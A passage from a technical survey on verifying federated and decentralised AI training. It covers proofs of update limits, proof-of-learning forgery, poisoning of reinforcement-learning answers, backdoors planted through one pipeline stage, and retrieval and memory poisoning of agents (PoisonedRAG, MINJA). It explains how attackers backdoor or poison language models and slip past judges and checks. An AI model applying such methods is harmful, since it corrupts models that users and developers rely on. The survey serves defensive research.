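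Secure aggregation can also leak more than intended. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a dishonest server sends specially designed models to certain participants to extract their updates. Participants can prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they received. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) notes that a server can also learn about individuals from the totals of many rounds if it does not choose the groups carefully. If one total covers participants A, B and C and the next covers only A and B, the difference approximates C's update.

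### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A sender can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is usually that the update is within a size limit. The limit may apply to the update's norm, or to the largest single number in it. In Armadillo, a round works roughly like this:

1. **Commit.** The sender encrypts its update and computes a commitment, a value that fixes the update without revealing it.
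2. **Prove.** The sender proves that the committed update is within the limit and that it is the same update as the encrypted one. Without the second part, C could prove that 4 is within the limit and then send 400.
3. **Verify.** The server checks the proofs and drops any sender whose proof fails.
4. **Sum.** The server adds the remaining encrypted updates. A randomly chosen committee of participants holds pieces of the senders' keys and gives the server only what it needs to decrypt the total.

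Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, describe a widely used kind of commitment, the Pedersen commitment:

$$c = mG + oH$$

Here $m$ is the secret value, $o$ is a random number that only the sender knows, and $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group. The random number hides $m$, and the sender cannot feasibly find another value that gives the same $c$.

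To prove that a committed number lies between 0 and 15, the sender can write it in binary and commit to each of the four digits. The sender then proves that every digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1)=0$, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits make up the number. C can do this for 4, which is 0100, but not for 400, which needs nine digits.

Checking only some of the numbers takes less computation but is risky. Bell and colleagues criticise an earlier system, zPROBE, for testing a random sample, because an attacker can ruin a model by changing one number by a large amount. Proofs can also cover more than size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions proofs that a sender carried out a training step correctly, but notes that practical systems tend to use simple statements because the senders have to compute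 the proofs.

### Splitting an update between servers

*Prio* (2017) uses several servers instead of masks. Each sender splits its value into random-looking shares, one for each server. With two servers and numbers that wrap around at 1,000, the three senders could do this:

| Sender | Value | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 641 | 362 |
| B | 5 | 738 | 267 |
| C | 4 | 102 | 902 |
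| Total | 12 | 481 | 531 |

Neither server can learn anything about a sender's value from its own share. Each server adds up its column, and the two totals give 481 + 531 = 1,012, which wraps around to 12. Each sender also supplies a proof that its value is valid, and the servers check the proof together without recombining the shares.

The servers could recover every value if they pooled their shares, so different organisations should run them. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026), a draft specification of the current version of Prio, states that no server sees an individual value as long as at least one server follows the protocol.

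A dishonest server can still falsify the total, which secure aggregation in general does not prevent (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *SealAgg*). *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers and adds secret check values to the shares, so that an honest server can detect changes made by the other. When no server conspires with a sender, AlphaFL takes 25% to 79% longer than ELSA, an earlier two-server system without this protection.

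### What the checks cost

The early systems made senders transmit a lot of data. RoFL (2021) requires a separate commitment for every number in the update. EIFFeL lets participants take the place of Prio's servers and can enforce any rule, but each participant's traffic grows with the square of the number of participants. ACORN commits to a whole update with a single 256-bit value, so its proofs add little traffic.

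The table is only a rough comparison because the researchers used different computers and settings. Kasyap and colleagues measured Prio alongside their own system, PRoVeFL, with 100 senders. RoFL's time comes from a separate test on CIFAR-10, and EIFFeL's is for a whole training round on handwritten digits.

| System | What it can check | Numbers in the update | Time per sender | Data sent per sender | If an update breaks the rule |
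|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | Many rules, here a size limit | 500,000 | 68 s | 262 MB | Servers reject it |
| RoFL | Size | 262,000 | 94 s | 51 MB | The round stops |
| EIFFeL | Any rule | 10,000 | 2.4 s per round | 94 MB | Server leaves it out |
| ACORN-detect | Size | 262,000 | 76 s | 0.8 MB | The round stops |
| Armadillo | Size | 16,000 | 15 s | 0.7 MB | Server leaves it out |
| PRoVeFL | Size, Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust | 500,000 | 0.7 s | 20 MB | Depends on the rule |

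Prio's figure of 262 MB no longer represents systems of its kind. A sender can give one server a short seed from which that server generates its share of the update. According to *PREAMBLE* (2025), the sender therefore transmits little more than one copy of the update, and proofs of the update's size add a negligible amount. *PINE* describes such a proof, which Rothblum, Omri and colleagues developed at Apple.

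The last column of the table matters because a system that stops whenever it finds an invalid update lets one malicious sender block every round. A second version of ACORN, ACORN-robust, finds and removes malicious senders, but it usually takes 9 to 13 rounds of messages, compared with 3 for Armadillo. Extra rounds are a problem on phones because the server waits for a fixed time in each round and drops anyone who is late. Losing 1% of senders per round adds up to about 20% over 20 rounds. In simulations with 1,000 senders and a limit of 10% on dropouts, Armadillo finished in 37 to 55 seconds, while ACORN-robust needed at least 203 to 341 seconds. The ACORN-robust figures are estimates by Ma and colleagues, because its designers never implemented it. Prio avoids much of this difficulty because a sender can leave once it has uploaded its shares.

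Model size is still a serious limitation. RoFL, ACORN and PRoVeFL have all run on a text model with 818,000 parameters, and Ma and colleagues say that large language models are outside Armadillo's scope. Sharing only an adapter would help, but a small LoRA for a model with 7 billion parameters can still contain about 4 million numbers. A laptop running ACORN-detect took almost 5 minutes to prepare an update of about a million numbers. At that rate, 4 million would take about 20 minutes. A phone was about three times slower than the laptop. The server ran out of memory while checking proofs from 500 senders for updates of 524,000 numbers or more.

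Newer proofs may take much less computing time. *LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) reports that a sender needed 0.02 seconds to prove that no number in a CIFAR-10 update exceeded a limit, compared with 78.7 seconds for ACORN. LZKSA can also prove that an update points in roughly the required direction.

### Running robust rules on hidden updates

Krum and the trimmed mean are much harder to apply than a size limit because they involve sorting and comparing. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that a program working on hidden numbers cannot take shortcuts that depend on those numbers, since the shortcuts would reveal something about them. Even comparing two values has to take as long as it would in the worst case.

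PRoVeFL avoids this by revealing part of the calculation. Senders multiply their updates by a common secret factor, encrypt them, and split them between servers. The servers compute the differences between the encrypted updates, then decrypt only these scaled differences. Because the factor is positive, scaling does not change the order of the differences, so Krum chooses the same update as it would without scaling. Traffic is still high for some rules. With 200 senders and 100,000 parameters, Krum required 26 GB and FLTrust about 0.5 GB.

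This hides less than secure aggregation does. If A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 4 and the secret factor is 1,000, the servers get a difference of about 2,000 between A and B and about 1,000 between C and each of the others. This reveals that C is roughly halfway between A and B, but not the values themselves. Kasyap and colleagues add small random numbers to stop a dishonest sender and server from working out the exact factor, but these numbers must be too small to change the order, so the rough proportions remain visible.

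Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a different compromise, in which the server sees every update but has to prove to everyone else that it excluded the outliers and combined the rest correctly. This protects participants from a server that falsifies the result, but it doesn't keep their updates secret from the server.

### Where these systems are in use

Bell and colleagues report that secure aggregation is used at large scale for predictive typing and text selection on phones. The best-documented systems that also check hidden inputs collect statistics rather than train models. For example, docs.rs' *prio 0.12.2* describes a Prio library used in Exposure Notifications Private Analytics, which gathered statistics from Covid-19 contact-tracing apps.

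Mozilla's Firefox browser uses Divvi Up, a Prio-type service from the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, to collect usage statistics. According to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026), Divvi Up has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, with peaks above 450 million a week. Running one of the two servers costs about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week, according to *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026). These reports contain simple measurements such as counts, which are far smaller than model updates.

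The protocol behind Divvi Up was still a draft standard in October 2026, when Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues published its twentieth version, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (2026). In 2024, engineers also proposed a standard for adding up gradients with a size limit. They based it on PINE and submitted it to the IETF, which develops internet standards.

Jones and Geoghegan found that the hardest part of deployment was finding an independent organisation to run the second server. Ma and colleagues raise a similar objection to multi-server designs, because users have little reason to believe that two servers are separate if one company runs both. Armadillo needs only one server, but its privacy guarantee assumes that this server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn about the data.

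### What a size limit prevents

With a limit of 15, C can no longer send 400. It can still send 15, which raises the total from 12 to 23, or 0, which lowers it to 8. The proof shows only that C's number is within the limit, not that it came from honest training.

*A Little Is Enough* shows that small updates can still do harm when many senders work together. If 50 of 1,000 senders send the same update at the maximum length of 1, they move the average by 0.05, which may be enough to reverse its direction late in training.

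Like clipping, a size limit works best against greatly enlarged updates. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which a limit loose enough to accept 90% of honest updates almost stopped these attacks. The server would reject the other 10% unless their senders shrank them first. The limit is much less effective against backdoors that affect only rare inputs. Jiang and colleagues report that these backdoors can last a long time, and that an attacker can maintain them by varying the strength of the attack.

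An attacker who knows the limit can also send an update just below it. AlphaFL calculates the limit from the senders' updates and keeps it secret. This is possible because the servers check the updates, whereas a sender that has to prove its own compliance normally needs to know the limit.

Adapters cause a further problem because a LoRA consists of two sets of numbers that the model multiplies. According to *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026), servers often combine the two sets separately, so checking each set reveals little about their joint effect. Suppose one sender's pair is (2, 0) and another's is (0, 2). Each product is 0, so neither adapter changes the model. But if the server averages the first numbers and the second numbers separately, it gets (1, 1), whose product is 1, so the combined adapter does change the model. A proof that every number is at most 2 would not reveal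 this change.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) found that traditional statistical defences fail against malicious LoRA updates, but that a trained classifier can often distinguish them from honest ones. The classifier has to examine individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

### Inspection inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can inspect updates without showing them to the server's operator. Lesaignoux and colleagues name SEAR as a system that does this. In general, the senders use attestation to check which program is running in the protected area of the server's processor, then encrypt their updates so that only that program can read them. The program can apply Krum, FLTrust or a classifier to the decrypted updates and release only the combined result. This avoids most of the extra work of calculating with hidden numbers, but the checks still have their usual weaknesses.

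The senders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has checked that the program does not leak updates. They also have to trust the operator not to use physical or side-channel attacks. Sorting is particularly risky because its steps can depend on the values. If the protection fails, the attacker can read every update in full, whereas a single dishonest server in Prio sees only random-looking shares.

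## Can a contributor prove that it did the work?

A size limit keeps a participant from sending an enormous update, but a participant who has done no training can still send a small, made-up one. Similarly, a company that pays a contractor to train a model cannot tell from the parameters it receives whether the contractor ran every step it charged for, left out some of the data or added data of its own.

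Training is a long series of steps. In each one, a program computes a gradient from a small batch of examples and uses it to adjust the parameters:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\, g_{i-1}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the parameters before and after the step, $g_{i-1}$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Anyone with the same parameters, examples and settings can repeat the step and compare results. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so the customer needs either a way to repeat fewer steps or a proof that is quicker to check than the training was to run.

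### Re-running a sample of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers keep records from which others can repeat parts of the training. They had two uses in mind: settling who owns a stolen model, and checking workers who train on someone else's behalf. The scheme works like this:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, every $k$ steps. It also records which examples it used in each step.
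2. The verifier loads one checkpoint, $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps and obtains $W'_{t+k}$.
3. The verifier compares this with the trainer's own next checkpoint, $W_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if the distance between them is below a threshold $\delta$.
4. The verifier does the same for as many segments as it can afford.

Suppose the verifier re-runs each segment with probability $p$, and $b$ segments are bad. The chance of re-running at least one bad segment is

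$$1-(1-p)^b$$

If the verifier re-runs 5% of the segments and 20 are bad, the chance of catching at least one is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With 90 bad segments it is 99%, but with only one it is 5%. A contractor who skips half of a long training run is almost certain to get caught, while a saboteur who needs to corrupt only one segment will usually escape. The verifier must choose the segments after the trainer has handed over its records. Otherwise the trainer can do honest work only on the segments it expects to be checked.

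To save effort, Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the largest updates, because a forged record tends to contain sudden jumps. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training. A year later, all seven of them helped write *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which reported serious weaknesses in the scheme. Its forgeries passed verification under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computing that earlier forgeries had needed. An attacker who knows how the verifier picks updates can steer it towards updates of the attacker's choosing.

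The threshold $\delta$ is another weakness, because an attacker can hide false steps within it. In one earlier attack, the forger invented checkpoints so close together that they differed by less than the threshold. Fang and colleagues found that this attack worked only when the verifier was lenient, for example if it let the model differ by 10% after 100 steps. Their own attacks did not need a lenient verifier. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the scheme without a better understanding of how deep learning behaves.

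Proof-of-learning would not stop every attacker even if nobody could forge it. *zkDL* (2023) points out that the method assumes a cheat who wants to use less compute than honest training requires. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to use just as much, or more.

### Why honest workers get different results

The verifier needs a threshold because two contributors can do the same step correctly and get different results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

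Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU adds up long lists of numbers by splitting them among many small processors, and different models of GPU split them differently. The results differ only slightly at first, but each step starts from the result of the last one, so two runs drift apart even when both are done honestly.

Requiring an exact match is risky. In *Ensuring Trustworthy Neural Network Training via Blockchain*, Navarro, Standing and colleagues propose a network whose members retrain selected intervals of a submitted model and treat any difference as a breach of integrity. Under that rule, an honest trainer could fail just because the verifier used a different chip.

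*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the differences by making every chip add numbers in the same order. Its software, RepOps, still lets a GPU divide up the work wherever the order doesn't matter. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on a T4, a smaller GPU. Training an adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 126% longer on the A100. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per worker, whereas developers often train with fewer bits and on many GPUs.

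Another method, from Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, calculates with extra digits and records how the trainer rounded in doubtful cases, so that the verifier can round the same way. Arun and colleagues report that it adds only 20% to 40% to the training time of GPT-2, an older language model. But for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, it produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per training step, and it assumes the extra digits are always enough to absorb the differences between the trainer's and verifier's calculations.

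### Settling a dispute between two workers

Once honest workers get identical results, a customer can give the same job to two of them and compare the hashes of their final parameters. If the hashes differ, at least one worker is wrong. The customer could find out which by repeating the training, but a customer that could do the training itself would not need the workers.

Verde, which comes mainly from the company Gensyn, uses a cheaper method called refereed delegation. The referee can be the customer's own modest computer. If the workers disagree after 8,000 steps of training, the dispute could go like this:

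1. Each worker sends the hashes of 20 checkpoints, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first place where the hashes differ.
2. Both workers re-run the 400 steps leading up to that place and send a hash for every 20 steps.
3. They re-run the 20 steps in which the first difference now appears and send a hash for each step. The referee now knows the first step on which they disagree.
4. They send hashes for the individual operations within that step, such as multiplying two matrices. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
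5. If the workers started that operation from the same numbers, the referee carries it out and sees who is wrong.

Each worker repeats about 420 steps, or 5% of the training. Saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 would reduce this to about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion parameters the checkpoints would fill several terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. The referee's single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Sometimes the referee doesn't have to calculate at all, because the hashes already show that one worker used the wrong operation or input.

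Verde needs only one honest worker, however many dishonest ones take part, because its referee can work out the disputed result for itself. Robust averaging usually needs an honest majority. If all of Verde's workers send the same false result, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore want workers who are unlikely to conspire or share a fault, as they might if they all rented machines in the same data centre.

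Hiring two workers at least doubles the cost. Including the extra time RepOps takes on an A100, the total is about 3.3 times the normal cost for the 1-billion-parameter model and 4.5 times for the 8-billion-parameter one. A more important limitation for federated learning is that the second worker and the referee need access to the training data, and a hospital that joined to keep its scans private can't share them with either.

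### A fingerprint at every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, return to random re-running and try to reduce the computation it needs and make it harder to evade. Their software runs alongside the training program. It records a fingerprint of the parameters before and after every update, along with a hash of the data, and re-runs a random 1% of the updates. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so the trainer cannot switch to other parameters in between without being detected. Because the re-running happens during training on the trainer's own hardware, differences between chips should cause little trouble.

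The fingerprint holds much less information than the parameters do, so some changes to the parameters don't alter it. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change almost certainly has to affect many parameters. When they searched for changes that would escape detection in a model with 100 million parameters, they still detected every altered model they reported.

The software made training take at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory for a model with 2 billion parameters. It almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough to poison a model. An older statistical method often missed undeclared data because it checked for signs that the model had learned the declared data, and those signs were still there when other data had been added.

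Liu and Sharma spread their simulated data attacks evenly over training. By the spot-check formula, an attacker who alters one update has a 99% chance of escaping a 1% sample, and the chance of detection reaches 95% only after about 300 altered updates. An attacker who could concentrate the poisoned data in a few updates would therefore be more likely to escape detection than these results suggest.

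The system's security also depends on a scrambled program on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot modify the program, copy its code or imitate its signatures. They call this an engineering assumption, and it seems weak against a trainer who fully controls the machine and has much to gain. They also describe a version that uses a cryptographic proof instead, but they introduced the scrambled program because it is faster.

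### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step, and the verifier does not have to trust the trainer's machine or find a second worker. The trainer commits to the data and starting parameters, writes each step as a set of equations, and proves that the new parameters satisfy them. Participants can use the same technique to prove that a hidden update is within a size limit, but in a proof of training the equations describe a whole training step.

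Most of the calculation in a training step is matrix multiplication, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. Many systems prove such sums with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the trainer claims that

$$f(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$$

adds up to 11 over the four cases in which $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

1. The trainer adds the two cases for $y$, leaves $x$ open and sends the result, $2 + 7x$. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
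2. The verifier picks a random $x$, say 5, for which $2 + 7x$ is 37. The trainer sends $f(5,y) = 11 + 15y$. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 37.
3. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 4, for which $11 + 15y$ is 71. It checks that $f(5,4)$ is also 71.

If the trainer had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the wrong value for almost any $x$ the verifier might pick. The trainer then has to defend that wrong value in the next step, and the last check exposes the error. A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left. In a real proof, the verifier checks the last value against the trainer's commitment and doesn't need to see the data.

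Some parts of a neural network, such as exponentials, are awkward to express as sums and products. For these, the trainer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values.

The early systems handled only small models. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zkDL proved one update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes per update for an image model of similar size. But Kaizen also combines the proofs of all the updates into one short proof, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

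Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters by proving only the training of an adapter, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), surveying such systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at two to four minutes per step on one GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, four minutes of fine-tuning would take almost three days to prove. Another system in the survey, VFT, needed 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but the survey gives no model size for it.

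Proofs are slow partly because GPUs are designed for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one adapter step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The program fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

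The table compares these approaches at the largest scale each reached. The last row covers a system that proves a finished model's test score instead of its training.

| System | Largest model | Cost | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine |
| Verde | 8 billion, adapter only | About 3 to 5 times the normal cost on an A100 | At least one worker |
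| zkLoRA | 13 billion, adapter only | About 1,000 times the normal time | The cryptography |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds per audit | The cryptography, and the choice of test |

Proving an adapter's training is much easier than proving the pretraining of a large model, in which every parameter changes over a far longer run. Liang, Guo and colleagues say in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that full proofs of training take too much computation to be practical for large language models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more hopeful in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). Secrecy may also be an obstacle for companies, because the proof hides the data and parameters, but the verifier has to know the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

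Liang and colleagues avoid much of the computation by having the trainer prove only how well the finished model performs. The auditor chooses a type of test, and the trainer commits to the model's parameters. The auditor then picks the test texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer runs the model on these texts and proves its score. The computation required does not depend on how long training took, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. Their timings cover the model's main operations but not every part of a complete proof.

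A proved score can replace a developer's unsupported claim about its model, but it doesn't show how the model came to perform that way. A backdoored model can still have a valid proof of a good score.

### Answers from outside workers

Some projects let strangers contribute computing power over the internet. Reinforcement learning suits these projects well. In this kind of training, a model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and the model learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Participants can exchange short texts instead of billions of parameters, so they don't need fast connections.

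In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Outside workers generated answers that the model learned from. To catch workers who used a model that took less computing power, Prime Intellect also required a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it wrote each answer. Its checking method, TOPLOC, runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for rounding differences. This is faster than writing the answer, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once.

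Fingerprints of this kind add little overhead, but they provide statistical evidence rather than a cryptographic guarantee, as Xia and colleagues note. The fingerprints are also meant to show that a worker used the right model, not that its answers are good to learn from.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed how much damage bad answers can do. They studied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from a group of answers to the same question. A program gives each answer a reward, $r_i$, and computes its advantage over the rest of the group:

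$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In these experiments, the reward depended only on whether the answer had the right format and the right final result. Suppose six of a group's 12 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six are wrong and earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every correct answer has an advantage of 1 and every wrong one has −1.

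The training program applies this one number to every token in the answer. If a correct answer also contains an irrelevant sentence, the model learns that sentence along with the arithmetic. An attacker can therefore plant almost anything in an answer as long as the format and the result are right. Blagoev and colleagues found that the attacker does not need to know the right result, because it could generate many answers, take the most common result and build the poisoned answer around it.

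In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the results of 100 training steps without a defence, and how two defences changed them.

| What the attacker taught | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| To include the phrase "All hail to the thief" | In almost 100% of answers after about 40 steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
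| That 2 and 2 make 5 | Succeeded about 90% of the time | Did not stop it | Stopped it only after about 50 steps |
| To load the attacker's software library in code | In more than 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To write needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The code attack may be the most serious in practice. The library can be harmless during training, and its owner can add malicious code after people have started using the model.

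In the token check, each participant runs the answers it receives through its own copy of the model and rejects any that contain a token outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This catches the planted phrase, which the model would hardly ever have written, but not the false sum, probably because 5 is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2+2=". The check also requires all participants to have the same model.

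In the other defence, a separate language model judges each answer and sets its reward to zero if it finds anything malicious. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted only 3.75% of answers with the planted phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum, but it also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of good solutions, but it let through 37% of answers with the planted phrase and often failed to note that the phrase was irrelevant. Blagoev and colleagues did not test answers written to fool the judge.

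In the lengthening attack, the attacker asked the shared model for 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. Neither defence stopped this, because the model really had written the answer and the answer was correct. A fingerprint like TOPLOC's would probably not help for the same reason. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting the length of answers to suit the task.

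They also suggest combining RepOps with a public random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so that others can reproduce each answer exactly. To stop the lengthening attack, the network would have to assign the seeds, because a participant who chose its own could still try 80 and send the longest answer.

The size of the threat also depends on who chooses the questions. If all participants answer the same questions, a small minority of attackers writes few of the answers in each group, and the planted-phrase attack fails when their share is very low. If each participant picks its own questions, an attacker writes every answer in its group, and the false-sum attack remained almost as effective with a smaller share of attackers. An open network would therefore be safer if several participants answered each question.

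### Models split across machines

A large model may not fit on a volunteer's computer, so some networks divide it into stages of several layers each and give every participant one stage. Each stage passes its output to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. A bad participant can corrupt the outputs or the gradients, and the error then spreads through the other stages. The usual form of robust averaging cannot check these messages, because it compares updates that different participants computed for the same parameters.

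*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted checking machines between the stages. These machines compare the values passing through with a running average of recent ones, and ban participants whose values are repeatedly unusual. The researchers tested this on a language model with 600 million parameters and 128 workers, a quarter of whom were malicious. The table shows some of the results. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Without an attack, it was 3.82.

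| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of a stage's output | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Outputs from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Random numbers instead of gradients | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients pointing the opposite way | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 10% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

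SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined the model, but it never flagged workers who flipped the signs of all or some of their gradient entries. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it misses do little harm. The losses mostly support this, although those attacks still made the model slightly worse.

The system was less reliable with larger models. In a test with 1.2 billion parameters, the system caught every attacker that sent old outputs, but most of the workers it flagged were honest. In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

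These results depend on the checking machines and the participants who run the first and last stages being honest. Everyone must also be honest during the first 1,000 steps, while the running averages settle, and fewer than half of the workers at any stage can be malicious. False alarms increase sharply when more than 60% of the attackers act together.

Loss is a poor measure of the danger from backdoors. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, found that a participant who controlled one middle stage of a model could plant a backdoor. The attack took place while participants were fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, divided into four stages, on conversations about finance. The attacker held the second stage and saw neither the users' text nor the model's answers.

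The resulting model gave safe responses to about 80% of harmful requests, the same as an unattacked model. When a request contained the trigger word, the rate fell to 6%. The loss on finance data hardly changed, so the other participants would have had little reason to suspect an attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

Ersoy and colleagues left defences to later work and did not test whether SENTINEL would detect the attack. An exact re-run of the attacker's stage should reveal the attack, because the parameters would not match those from honest training. But RepOps cannot yet guarantee identical results when a worker spreads training over several GPUs, and comparing a stage split across different people's machines would be even harder.

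### Correct training on bad inputs

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that fails if the trainer uses an example from outside an approved dataset, skips an update or changes a setting. But if the approved dataset contains wrong labels or poisoned documents, the proof is still valid and the model still learns from them.

The training rules can also be flawed. In *Hail to the Thief*, the honest participants calculated their updates correctly but still learned the planted phrase, because the agreed reward gave full marks to answers that contained it. A proof of training would have confirmed that they had applied that reward correctly.

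A proof can still help investigators later by tying a model to particular data. With access to the model and the training data, a verifier can use Liu and Sharma's certificates to check whether the trainer used a given example. If someone discovers that a document is poisoned, the verifier can identify the certified models trained on it, but the certificates cannot show that the document was poisoned.

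## How can agents check shared documents, memories and skills?

An attacker can alter what an agent does without changing its parameters, by planting false or harmful content in the documents it looks up, the memories it keeps or the skills it installs. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. People can read most of this content, but plausible false statements are hard to tell from true ones.

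### Poisoned documents

Agents that look up stored texts use a program called a retriever, which turns the question and each text into a list of numbers. The retriever then gives the language model the texts whose numbers are most similar to the question's, usually no more than 20. An attacker therefore has to outweigh only those few texts, not the whole database.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few planted texts can make a model give an attacker's chosen answer to a question. The retriever must select the planted text, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The researchers wrote each text in two parts, one to meet each requirement. If the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the first part can repeat the question and the second can state that Tim Cook is the CEO.

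In one experiment, an attacker planted five malicious texts for each target question in a database of 2,681,468 texts, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. Rewording the questions and filtering out unnatural text did not stop the attack.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that these attacks work only when planted texts outnumber texts with the correct answer among those the retriever selects. They can also succeed much less often against other systems. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on an assistant for UK building regulations, five planted passages per target succeeded on only 33 of 150 targets. This rate understated the harm. The assistant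 repeated a forged amendment notice in every case, but a scoring method that checked only the values in its answers judged most of them correct. The thesis also tested a three-layer defence, but the layers affected one another so strongly that it was impossible to say how much each contributed.

### Planted memories

A planted memory can persist after its source has left the agent's context. For example, an agent may read a web page in one session, its memory program stores a summary, and a later session retrieves the summary without the page. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack in which the stored text has no effect until a user's question contains a trigger.

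In 2025, Dong and colleagues used an attack called MINJA to show that a user can plant memories in an agent just by talking to it. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA got its records into memory in over 95% of attempts and achieved the attacker's aim in over 70% on most datasets. Moderation filters did not stop it because the planted instructions looked like reasonable requests, such as one to refer to a different database record. But the 2026 paper cautions that Dong and colleagues tested MINJA mostly under idealised conditions.

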